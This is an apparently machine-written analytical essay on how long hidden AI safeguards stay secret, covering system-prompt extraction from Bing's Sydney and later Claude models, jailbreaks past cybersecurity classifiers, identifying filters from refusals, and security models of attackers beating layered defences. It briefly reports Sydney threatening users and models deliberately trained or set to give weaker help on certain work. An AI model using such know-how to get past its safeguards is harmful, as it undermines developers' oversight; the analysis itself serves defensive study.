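# How quickly hidden AI safeguards are uncovered

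## What is hidden in AI safeguards and how exposure is dated

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to keep people from misusing an AI system or to keep the system from producing harmful output. Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use many safeguards at once. They describe much of this publicly, mostly in system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to report their tests and safeguards. They also withhold the instructions they give the chatbot, the rules and thresholds of its filters, and occasionally the fact that a filter exists.

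Developers usually hide details of their safeguards because the details would help attackers. The safeguards chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a public summary of a longer internal report, and OpenAI kept the rest private because it includes "information potentially useful to attackers". Security engineers call this security through obscurity when a defence relies on attackers not knowing how it works. How far anyone can rely on such a defence depends partly on how long attackers remain ignorant. Measuring that time requires choosing a start and an end date, because "launch" and "exposure" can each refer to several different events.

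### The safeguards that one request meets

Suppose someone asks a commercial chatbot for help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. Most people who ask this are students or scientists, but a very few may want a weapon. The steps described below for handling such a request combine what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own products, and a given chatbot may not use every step.

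A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave, such as what name to use, which subjects to avoid, and when to send people elsewhere. The user does not see it, but the model processes it together with the user's question, which is why prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal its system prompt) is possible. Users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot extracted its system prompt in 2023 and learned its code name, Sydney.

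The question then goes to a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. Engineers also call it a moderation filter or a guardrail. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple arrangement in which an input classifier blocks a bad request before it reaches the main model. OpenAI's version for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, has two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a message touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity, and passes any message it flags to a slower model to check more closely.

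If the request gets through, the main model may still decline it. Developers train models to refuse, partly by attacking them with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should block) and then training them to resist. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk, so two people can ask the same question on the same day and get different answers.

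For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on the patterns inside Astra while the model writes its answer. If a pattern looks dangerous, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check blocks the answer or lets it continue. The slower second-tier model sorts answers into threat categories and blocks the high-risk ones.

A safeguard can send a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a cybersecurity classifier that blocks some requests to Claude Fable 5, which was then the company's strongest generally available model. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 receives those requests instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic handles biology questions the same way.

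The text that reaches the user may carry a watermark, a statistical signal that someone with the key can detect, but the watermark doesn't block anything by itself. The last safeguard applies to the account. If a user's activity crosses certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may review the account more deeply using automated tools and sometimes human reviewers, and can then restrict or ban it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, compare this kind of layering to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and the hope is that they do not line up. Companies' approaches also vary widely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so an attacker may learn little about one developer's safeguards from a leak at another.

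An ordinary user has only black-box access to the system, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect its code or weights. Each output is an answer, a refusal or a notice. The input classifier, the main model and the output classifier can each produce a refusal, and these refusals may look identical to the user.

### What a developer can keep secret

The most basic fact a developer can hide about a safeguard is that it exists. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026, when it disclosed a safeguard but planned to hide whether it was acting on a given conversation. Fable 5's system card said that the model would give less effective help with requests to build frontier AI models. Users would get no notice of this, although they did get notice of blocks on biology and cybersecurity. The system card was 319 pages long, but anyone who read far enough could learn of the safeguard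 from the start. The software developer Simon Willison publicised the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), quoting Anthropic's estimate that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the measures visible.

A developer can also hide how a safeguard works, but a fair amount of this is now public. OpenAI has published its two tiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, produces training examples from them and trains the classifier on those examples.

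The constitution itself does not appear there. It is a secret about contents, meaning the exact rules, word lists and thresholds. Leaks of contents are hard to date because the contents change. Over several weeks in the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution and retrained the classifier because the launch version produced so many false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or alters). In Anthropic's tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anyone who had worked out the June rules perfectly would have had an outdated copy by mid-August. OpenAI likewise expects its thresholds for acting against accounts to keep changing, and they already differ between products.

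A key is a different kind of secret, and the watermark is the clearest example. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method publicly as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, and normally a random number determines the choice. With the watermark, the key and the previous few words determine it instead. The result still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether a long run of choices matches it. Everything except the key is public, roughly as Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography recommends. A developer can replace a key without redesigning anything, which is the practical difference from a list of blocked words.

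### Discovery, recovery and bypass

A safeguard loses some of its secrecy when someone learns that it exists, and more when someone recovers its contents. Its protection fails when someone gets past it. These events need not happen in that order.

Suppose an online shoe shop has a customer-service bot whose system prompt tells it to grant refunds of up to £40 and never to mention the limit. One customer notices that large refunds always need "a colleague" and concludes that there is a limit. Another gets the bot to print its instructions and reads the figure. A third keeps trying until the bot refunds £90, and so gets past the limit without knowing the amount or even that a limit exists.

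The third customer needed only black-box access and some patience, because each reply showed whether the last attempt had worked and one success was enough. Recovering the rule, by contrast, requires finding out how the bot treats every amount.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 12 June the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards by prompting alone. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government imposed export controls that day, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's account doesn't say how many hours the researchers spent or what the work cost, and nothing in it suggests that they recovered the classifier's rules.

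Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it judged that the Amazon technique had unlocked only requests within that margin. It has an obvious interest in that judgement, though it also reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones, which work across a wide range of blocked requests. On 30 June it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A date for "the first jailbreak" therefore means very little unless the kind of jailbreak is also given.

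Knowing what safeguards contain does not guarantee a way past them. OpenAI let its own testers read Astra's internal safeguard policies and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In one measured part of this work, running Astra alone took an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The testers found new jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. Four outside firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI believes that this inside view makes jailbreaks easier to find, which suggests that secrecy makes attacks harder. OpenAI reports no matching search by people without that view, so we cannot tell from these figures how much harder.

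In a middle case, an attacker learns which filter a chatbot uses but has not yet bypassed it. Yang and colleagues built test chatbots around two language models, put different filters in front of them, and tried to identify the filter with only black-box access. They prepared fifty test prompts for each of four open-source filters, and from the refusals alone they could tell without error whether a given one of the four was screening the inputs. Anyone can download an open-source filter, so an attacker who knows its name can study a copy in private. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks designed for a known filter outperformed black-box attacks.

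A developer can close a bypass by training a new classifier, but once people have read a leaked rule, the developer can only change it. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and the company brought Fable 5 back on 1 July.

### When the clock starts and stops

The lifespan of secrecy is the time from public release to the first correct public account of what was hidden. Both dates take some care to define.

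Products reach the public in steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) outlined the model's safeguards on 1 September 2026. OpenAI released Astra two days later, but gave its most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers. For most purposes, general release is the fairest starting point, because an announcement gives outsiders nothing to probe and a limited preview gives a few people a head start. A safeguard added later should be dated separately, so the classifier that came with Fable 5's return dates from 1 July, not 9 June. Whether the nineteen days of suspension should count towards the age of the older safeguards is a judgement call, since they remained secret but nobody outside could test them.

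The date of exposure is harder to establish. The first public claim may be wrong, because a chatbot asked for its instructions can make up plausible ones. Confirmation from the developer is much stronger evidence, but the developer decides when to give it and may never do so. A workable compromise is to use the date of the first public claim, but only if later evidence supports it, such as a second person independently recovering the same text.

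The shoe shop example shows how much the choice of dates affects a secret's measured lifespan. The shop announces its bot on 1 March, lets 200 regular customers try it from 10 March and opens it to everyone on 1 April. On 20 March a preview customer gets the bot to print its system prompt and shows two friends. On 3 April a stranger does the same and posts an accurate copy on a forum. The shop confirms the text on 2 May. These dates give the following lifespans, in days.

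| Clock starts at | Private discovery, 20 March | First public post, 3 April | Confirmation, 2 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 1 March | 19 | 33 | 62 |
| Limited preview, 10 March | 10 | 24 | 53 |
| General release, 1 April | −12 | 2 | 31 |

A newspaper's report that the secret lasted two days and the shop's reply that it lasted two months could both be true, depending on which dates they used. The negative number is correct because a small group already knew the secret before the public could use the bot. If the shop had raised its limit to £50 in mid-April, the text it confirmed in May would have described an earlier version of the bot.

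Software security has dealt with the same difficulty for longer. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a framework that gives a single flaw nine dates, including when it entered the software, when someone discovered it, when the vendor heard of it, when the public did, and when users installed the fix. Its designers tested the framework on cases they had direct knowledge of, and noted that the companies and coordinators who handle flaws rarely make this timing public.

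### Secrets that never get a date

Any list of exposed secrets leaves out the ones nobody has noticed. Fable 5's silent measures could have gone unnoticed in this way. A user who gets a weak answer cannot easily tell deliberate interference from an ordinary bad answer, and with 0.03% of traffic affected, few users would have had other cases to compare. Willison's post quoted Anthropic's own description of the measures and did not rely on anyone having detected them in use.

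Averaging only known leaks makes exposure look faster than it is. If three of five hidden rules came out after 2, 5 and 30 days and the other two are still secret after 300, a list of known leaks includes only the first three, which average about 12 days. The median for all five is 30 days, but their average can't be calculated while two remain secret.

Discoveries that people keep to themselves are missing too. OpenAI pays outside researchers for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards, but its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) places all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The public may never hear if someone wins it. Criminals and intelligence services also have reasons to keep their discoveries secret. The first public account of a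 safeguard may therefore come long after its first discovery, making the recorded lifespan too long, which is the opposite of the error caused by unnoticed secrets.

Researchers who study software flaws have sometimes overcome this problem by obtaining private records. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* used data on real zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which nobody has publicly released a fix, partly to help governments decide whether to disclose the ones they hold. The equivalent records for AI safeguards would have to come from developers' bounty programmes and attackers.

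## What security theory predicts about secret defences

Many exposures are never dated, so it helps to work out beforehand what pattern the dated ones should show. Security engineers have argued about this since the nineteenth century, and one of their founding texts, *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), includes a case in which we know roughly how long it took to break a cipher. Its author, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, tells how an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it. His son read the dispatch within a few hours.

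### Keys and designs

Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use for years. The most famous is that the system must not need secrecy and should do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Another is that the correspondents can remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. He objected to relying on secret tables, codebooks and machines, because many people had to carry them and the army could lose one in any engagement. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

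Engineers now state Kerckhoffs's principle as the rule that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same assumption about the attacker in his mathematical treatment of ciphers in the 1940s. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives his version as "The enemy knows the system." Shannon's enemy also knows every key the sender might have chosen and how likely each one is, but not which one the sender chose.

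A key is easy to replace because the design works equally well with any key, so two correspondents can agree on a new number and keep using the same machines. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two further reasons to prefer secret keys to secret algorithms. People can use different keys at different times and places, so a lost key does damage only where and when it was used. And if a key is random, its owner can calculate how much guessing an attacker faces, whereas nobody can predict how hard a design is to guess. That calculation covers only guessing, however. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet Kerckhoffs reckoned that one line of text was generally enough to break it.

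Most AI safeguards have no part that works like a key (the watermark is an exception). A classifier's rules are part of its design, so replacing them means writing new rules, retraining, and checking that harmless requests still get through, as Anthropic had to do with its biology classifier. Users mostly face the same rules, so one person's discovery is useful to many others. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but whoever extracted the old text can probably extract the new text the same way.

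### Secrecy as delay

Kerckhoffs disagreed with contemporaries who thought a cipher that takes four hours to break is good enough because orders in the field matter for only three or four hours and the army can always change the key. He pointed out that a besieged commander's message to a relief force stays sensitive for longer than a day. An enemy that breaks one message can also immediately read every other message in the same key. Kerckhoffs himself insisted on changeable keys, but he warned against relying on people to change them during the upheavals of a long campaign.

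The same objections apply to AI safeguards. A month's delay is useful if the developer uses it to find and fix the flaw, but much less useful if the first person to get past the safeguard finds a universal jailbreak, which is like a broken key that exposes a whole correspondence.

There is still a good case for using secrecy to delay attackers. CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, published a defence of secrecy by an author who takes some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the 1990s. The author argues that hiding details makes an attacker do more work, and that a flaw no attacker has found is not yet a real vulnerability. Secrecy becomes a problem when the owners learn of a flaw and try to hide it indefinitely.

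Delay also often gives defenders time to prepare a patch before they announce a problem. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, interviewed network security experts for a draft paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). They told him that knowledge of a new attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script that somebody else wrote, and they are stuck if a step fails.

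Secrecy can also deny attackers feedback. Swire contrasts a pit covered with leaves and a hidden camera. Anyone who sees a friend fall into the pit knows where it is, but an intruder can walk past the camera every night and learn nothing, unless the owner publishes the pictures. In 1917 British intelligence made the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico, look like a leak from inside the Mexican government so that Germany would not realise Britain could read its codes. A chatbot's refusal is like the pit, since the user sees it. Account monitoring and safeguards that act without notifying the user are more like the camera.

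Keeping a defence secret means that fewer people check its design. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, argue from the history of cryptography that open analysis exposes weaknesses the designers had not thought of.

### Swire's model and the public chatbot

Swire later wrote in a mailing-list post, *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), that his work asked how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises. He answers in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) by comparing how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Telling an enemy where the minefield is helps only the enemy. Publishing a flaw in widely used software may tell attackers little they don't already know, while alerting thousands of owners that they need a patch. A chatbot is closer to the minefield in one respect, because the developer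 runs it centrally and can patch it for everyone without telling anyone. Outsiders might still spot faults that the developer missed.

In Swire's model, the value of secrecy depends on five variables: how well the defence works against a first attack, how many attacks occur, how much attackers learn from each one, how much they share with each other, and how well the defender can change the defence between attacks. A hidden pit, for example, works well the first time but badly once trespassers return or tell others about it.

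A chatbot's hidden rules probably work quite well against a first attack, because someone who asks once, in plain words, for something dangerous doesn't know what the filter detects. But each further attempt takes almost no effort, so an attacker can make thousands. To show the scale of repeated attacks in 2001, Swire cited the US military's report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. A popular chatbot could plausibly face far more.

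The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected that counting attacks makes little sense because attackers usually have a copy of the program and can run it as often as they like. He considered web applications one of very few exceptions. A chatbot on the developer's own servers is a similar exception, because the developer can log each message, limit how many an account sends, and ban the account. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained network the developer has published, has a copy they can run as often as they like, as Aitel thought attackers usually did.

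How much attackers learn from each attempt is hard to estimate. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that defenders who underestimate this make bad decisions, because they tell themselves an attack will take weeks. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard, and his model uses only rankings of high and low. Someone attacking a chatbot sees at once whether the last wording worked, but the reply may not reveal which safeguard blocked it, although Yang and colleagues identified a filter from refusals alone.

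Swire compared communication among hackers to that among video game players, who post walkthroughs almost as soon as a game comes out. A jailbreak can be easier to share than an ordinary software attack because it may be only text. A beginner who would have got stuck at step 23 of a script can copy and paste that text.

The developer's clearest advantage is in altering the defence. A chatbot's developer can install a new filter centrally once it is ready, whereas a company that sells packaged software has to get its patch to millions of users without also informing the attackers. Swire also suggested shipping software in five, fifty or five million slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy might fail on the next. A chatbot's developer could likewise give different accounts different filters, but this would require more testing and confuse more customers.

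### Anderson's symmetry

Over time, openness also helps defenders find and correct their own mistakes. Swire's model counts this in favour of disclosure, but its high and low rankings cannot show whether this benefit outweighs the help to attackers. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, used mathematics from the study of software reliability to try to work out which side gains more from openness.

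Suppose a large program has many bugs, testers try inputs at random, and the developer removes each bug they find. Testers find the easy bugs first. Anderson shows that after a large number of tests t, the chance that the next test finds a failure is about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was at the start.

Now hide the design, so that every bug takes λ times as much testing to find. An attacker's tests become λ times less productive, which looks like a gain for the defence. But if the defenders' testers worked under the same handicap, their t tests did the work of only t/λ and left more bugs behind. The attacker's chance per test is therefore

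(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t,

which is what it was before. With λ = 7, a bug that used to take ten minutes to find takes seventy, for attacker and defender alike.

Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, later recalled that some readers took this as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The result holds under its assumptions, but several of these look doubtful for AI.

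The most important assumption is that secrecy hinders both sides equally. But OpenAI's testers could read Astra's safeguard policies and its reasoning, so secrecy slowed only the outsiders. Anderson had considered this for ordinary software and thought the difference would become negligible. Dozens of paid testers might work on the source code for a year, but tens of thousands of outside users would then test the product without it, and their effort would soon outweigh the paid testers' work even if λ were 100. Automated testing on the scale of OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in Astra may have changed that balance.

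The mathematics also requires developers to remove bugs as fast as testers find them, without reintroducing any. Companies did not always manage this with ordinary software. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Retraining a classifier is harder to control than correcting a line of code, because it can change the classifier's behaviour on many requests at once and may reopen an old gap.

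Flaws may also be very numerous and individually very rare. Anderson's example is a system with a million bugs, each turning up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly 1,000, so the chance that the defender has removed the attacker's bug is about one in a thousand. AI safeguards may well have flaws of this kind, because people can phrase a harmful request in an enormous number of ways. If they do, attackers have a large advantage whether or not the design is public.

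### The half-life of a secret

In 2015 Swire applied the term "half-life" to intelligence secrets. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* sets out his argument that secrets which might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner.

Suppose each attempt exposes the secret with probability p, regardless of how earlier attempts turned out. The secret then survives n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 0.69/p attempts. The table is based on 100,000 attempts a day.

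| Chance per attempt | Attempts until exposure is as likely as not | Half-life | Time until exposure is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 0.7 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 | 7 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 1.9 years | 8.2 years |

A defence that fails once in a million attempts has an even chance of lasting a week, though it looks excellent to its developer. Making the secret ten times harder to expose does not make it last longer if ten times as many people are trying.

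Real attempts are not independent, so the estimated half-lives can be too short or too long. Many attackers try the same thing. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 daily attempts are distinct, the half-life in the first row rises from 0.7 days to 69 days.

Learning and sharing shorten the half-life. If p starts at one in a million and doubles every day as people build on each other's partial successes, the half-life drops from seven days to three. If the developer patches the filter every two days, and each patch resets p to one in a million, the half-life recovers to about five days. More frequent patching cannot raise it above seven days unless the new filters are also better than the old one.

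Learning makes a much larger difference when a system has several layers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) uses the same survival formula for this case. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was writing about computer networks, but the arithmetic also applies to AI safeguards. If an attacker must beat k layers in a single attempt, and each layer fails with probability p, then pᵏ replaces p in the formula. Five layers that each fail 1% of the time let through one attempt in ten billion. At 100,000 attempts a day, the average wait for a successful attack is about 274 years.

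Lohn then considers attackers who learn, so that once one of them has beaten a layer, it stays beaten. On average, they fail only k(1 − p)/p times before getting through every layer. For the same five layers, that is 495 failed attempts, or about seven minutes' worth.

Actual attackers must take somewhere between seven minutes and 274 years, a range too wide to be a useful forecast. How long they take depends heavily on feedback, because an attacker cannot build on beating the first layer without knowing they have beaten it. A chatbot whose refusals all look alike withholds that information. This may be the theory's best argument for secrecy, and it concerns what the system reveals in use more than whether its written rules stay private.

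Detecting attackers also helps. Lohn models a defence with 15 layers, each taking about 20 attempts to break. On each attempt, the defender has a 5% chance of noticing the attacker, who must then start again against repaired defences. Even with 100,000 attackers, each learning from experience, the chance that any of them gets through is below 5%. Lohn assumes that attackers share little because they fear the defender is listening. Swire expected hackers to share what they learn because it wins them glory. If Swire is right about jailbreakers, Lohn's figure is too low, though public sharing also shows the developer what to repair.

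### Predictions to check against the record

Aitel complained that Swire's article made untestable claims and never defined an "effective" defence. With dates of release and exposure, at least some of these ideas can be disproved if they are wrong.

- Secrets that anyone can probe cheaply, getting an answer each time, should come out within days or weeks of general release, and sooner for popular products than for obscure ones. System prompts are the obvious case. If popular chatbots had kept theirs for years, the argument from repeated attacks would be in trouble.
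- Secrets that give attackers no feedback, such as the rules for monitoring accounts, should last much longer. Keys should outlast designs of the same age.
- If all secrets were equally hard to expose and all attempts were independent, the same share of the surviving secrets would come out each week. A rush in the first days followed by a long tail would suggest that some secrets are far harder than others. Exposures that become more frequent as a safeguard ages would suggest learning.
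- A rewritten prompt or retrained filter should fall faster than the original did if the old technique still works on it. It should last longer if the developer changed whatever the technique depended on.
- An experiment could measure Anderson's λ directly. Two equally skilled teams would attack the same safeguards for the same number of hours, and only one team would see the design. If both found jailbreaks at about the same rate, hiding the design would be buying the developer very little. If the informed team were ten times faster, secrecy would be multiplying the attackers' work by about ten for as long as it lasted.

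## Leaked system prompts, from Bing's Sydney in 2023 to 2026

Anyone with an account can repeatedly ask a chatbot for its system prompt. If the arithmetic of repeated attempts is right, the prompts of popular chatbots should leak within days or weeks. The best-documented leak is that of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, which reporters followed day by day and Microsoft confirmed. The Claude prompts that leaked in 2026 came out even faster and were far longer, but it is harder to tell how much of their text is accurate.

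### Sydney, 7 to 14 February 2023

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February and opened a preview the same day, but at first only a limited group of testers could use the chatbot. The next day one of them, a Stanford computer science student named Kevin Liu, got the chatbot to print the instructions that came before his conversation. He had the same black-box access as other testers, and press reports mention no cost.

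Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) printed some of the rules. The chatbot, codenamed Sydney, had to introduce itself as Bing and could not disclose its codename. It also could not reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, and it had to decline requests for jokes that could hurt a group of people. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* reported more than thirty rules in total, and Liu also recovered details of the formats in which the chatbot could answer.

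One rule, as quoted by Willison (2023), required Sydney to decline if a user asked to see or change its rules, because they were "confidential and permanent". The rules stayed confidential for about a day. They were also not permanent, since a Microsoft spokeswoman described them the following week as part of an "evolving list of controls".

On Thursday another student, Marvin von Hagen, recovered the same list with a different technique. By Friday Liu's first technique had stopped working. Liu told Ars Technica he doubted Microsoft had done more than adjust a content filter, then got the prompt again with another approach. The model could still output the text, so blocking one technique protected it only briefly.

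Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the rules were genuine, according to The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*. The company said Sydney was an internal name for an earlier chat experiment and that it was phasing the name out. The prompt had stayed hidden for one day before the first correct public account, and Microsoft confirmed it after seven. That first account appeared before general release, so the lifespan is negative if counted from that date.

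The leak left much unknown, including which model Bing was using. The Decoder inferred that it was GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, because the prompt gave 2021 as the limit of Sydney's own knowledge. The prompt was genuine, but the inference was wrong, because Bing was running an early version of GPT-4.

The rules were also a poor guide to the chatbot's behaviour. One required positive answers, but within days the chatbot was threatening users, including von Hagen. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns and rewrote parts of the prompt, so Liu's copy was out of date.

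### The Claude leaks of 2026

By 2026, a new Claude model's system prompt could be expected to leak on the day the model was released. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and a copy of its prompt, about 120,000 characters long, appeared online the same day. A copy of Claude Opus 5's prompt, about 200,000 characters long, appeared on 24 July, the date of the earliest version on Anthropic's own page for that prompt, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

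Within hours of Claude Fable 5.1's release on 1 September, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as its system prompt. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), gave its length as more than 275,000 characters. Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* gives a file size of 269 kilobytes, or about the same number of characters. This agreement shows only that both reports describe the same file.

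Pliny posted an even longer text for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, just over two hours after the model's release. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) counted 953,659 characters. Pliny had obtained this copy through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The report gives no cost, and the time since release may differ from the time the work took. Someone who had already extracted the prompts of earlier versions would have had techniques to try.

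| Product | Release | First public extraction | Developer's confirmation | Lifespan of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot (Sydney) | 7 February 2023 (limited preview) | 8 February 2023 | 14 February 2023 | About 1 day |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Shorter published version only | Under 1 day |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Shorter published version only | Under 1 day |
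| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Within hours | Shorter published version only | Hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Same day | Shorter published version only | Just over 2 hours |

The lifespans for Claude depend on the leaked texts being accurate. Each release counts as a new secret in these figures, although much of the wording carries over from one version to the next.

### What Anthropic publishes and what leaks

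Anthropic publishes a core prompt for each of these models, so only part of what leaks was secret. Its page for Fable 5, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), is about 22,300 characters long. The leaked versions have grown much faster than the published ones.

| Model | Published (characters) | Leaked (characters) | Published length as a share of leaked length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | about 22,300 | about 120,000 | 19% |
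| Claude Opus 5 | about 22,000 | about 200,000 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 27,000 | about 275,000 | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 31,881 | 953,659 | 3% |

Pliny complained in September that Anthropic had published only a tenth of the prompt, and by November the share had fallen to a thirtieth. But most of the November text was documentation. About 330,000 characters describe 128 tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like search the web or edit a file. The Fable 5 leak had covered 18 tools and the Fable 5.1 leak 46. Another 428,000 characters are manuals for 44 tasks, such as claiming expenses or phoning a restaurant, a call that Claude must begin by introducing itself as an AI assistant. The remaining 196,000 or so characters cover behaviour, memory and safety, and Anthropic's published text is about a sixth as long as that portion.

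Even a sixth may be too low, because the two texts may come from different products. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes prompts for its website and mobile apps but not for Claude Code, where Pliny got his copy. Some of the missing text may never have been in the ordinary chatbot's prompt.

Willison did find a clear gap in the published prompts for the chatbot itself. The Fable 5 prompt let Claude use a tool to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned the tool, but when Willison asked the model about it, the reply included detailed rules for its use. According to the reply, Anthropic adds further instructions to the core prompt depending on which features a user has switched on.

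Some of the leaked material was already public. 凤凰网 listed a ban on drawing Sonic the Hedgehog among the revelations of the Fable 5.1 leak, along with an exception for works from before 1929. Willison found both in the prompt that Anthropic had published.

The published text also lists six warnings that Anthropic may send to Claude during a conversation, for example when a classifier fires, but gives no thresholds. Under a rule in the Fable 5 version, when Claude declines something for child-safety reasons, it must state the principle but must not reveal which cues it noticed or where the line is, because explaining the line would teach people how to get around it. Anthropic published this rule and hid only the details it protects, whereas Microsoft tried to hide its whole list of rules.

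According to 凤凰网, the leaked Fable 5.2 text includes a statement that Anthropic deliberately trained the model to be worse at optimising kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. It also includes an instruction for Claude to doubt its own judgement on such work. If the passage is genuine, the leak revealed a safeguard built into the model's weights as well as the prompt's instructions.

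Anthropic's own pages hint at a change in the same area. The Opus 5 prompts of 24 July and 30 October list biology, cybersecurity and research on language models as areas where Fable has extra safety measures, but the 9 November version omits language-model research. A careful reader could have noticed this without extracting a prompt, though the edit alone does not show what changed in the product.

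### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A chatbot produces its "system prompt" the same way it produces any other text, so it can make one up. Reporters were rightly cautious about Sydney at first. Business Insider hedged its headline, *The GPT-powered Bing chatbot may have just revealed its secret alias* (2023), and The Decoder warned that the whole text might be hallucinated or outdated. Liu acknowledged that the text contained an odd date and added that the chatbot kept reciting similar text.

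Extracting the same text twice is some evidence that a claimed prompt is genuine, but how much depends on why an invented text might repeat. Suppose that half of all claimed prompts are genuine, that a genuine one comes out the same way twice 95% of the time, and that an invented one does so 30% of the time. A match then raises the chance that the prompt is genuine from 50% to 76%. But if the model has memorised a false or outdated version, perhaps from an old leak in its training data, it might repeat that version 90% of the time, and a match would raise the chance only to 51%.

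Von Hagen's replication was better evidence than Liu repeating his own request, because a made-up answer should change when the technique does. Both answers still came from the same model, so they were not fully independent. Microsoft's confirmation settled the matter because the company could look up the real text.

Comparison with a published prompt can partly replace such confirmation. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) draws on a public collection of leaks other than Pliny's. It reproduces an older passage on lists and bullet points that matches Anthropic's published Fable 5 prompt word for word. The match supports the authenticity of that passage, but it is weak evidence for text that Anthropic has not published. A forger could copy the official prompt and invent the rest, and a model could recite the familiar part correctly and then make up plausible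 text.

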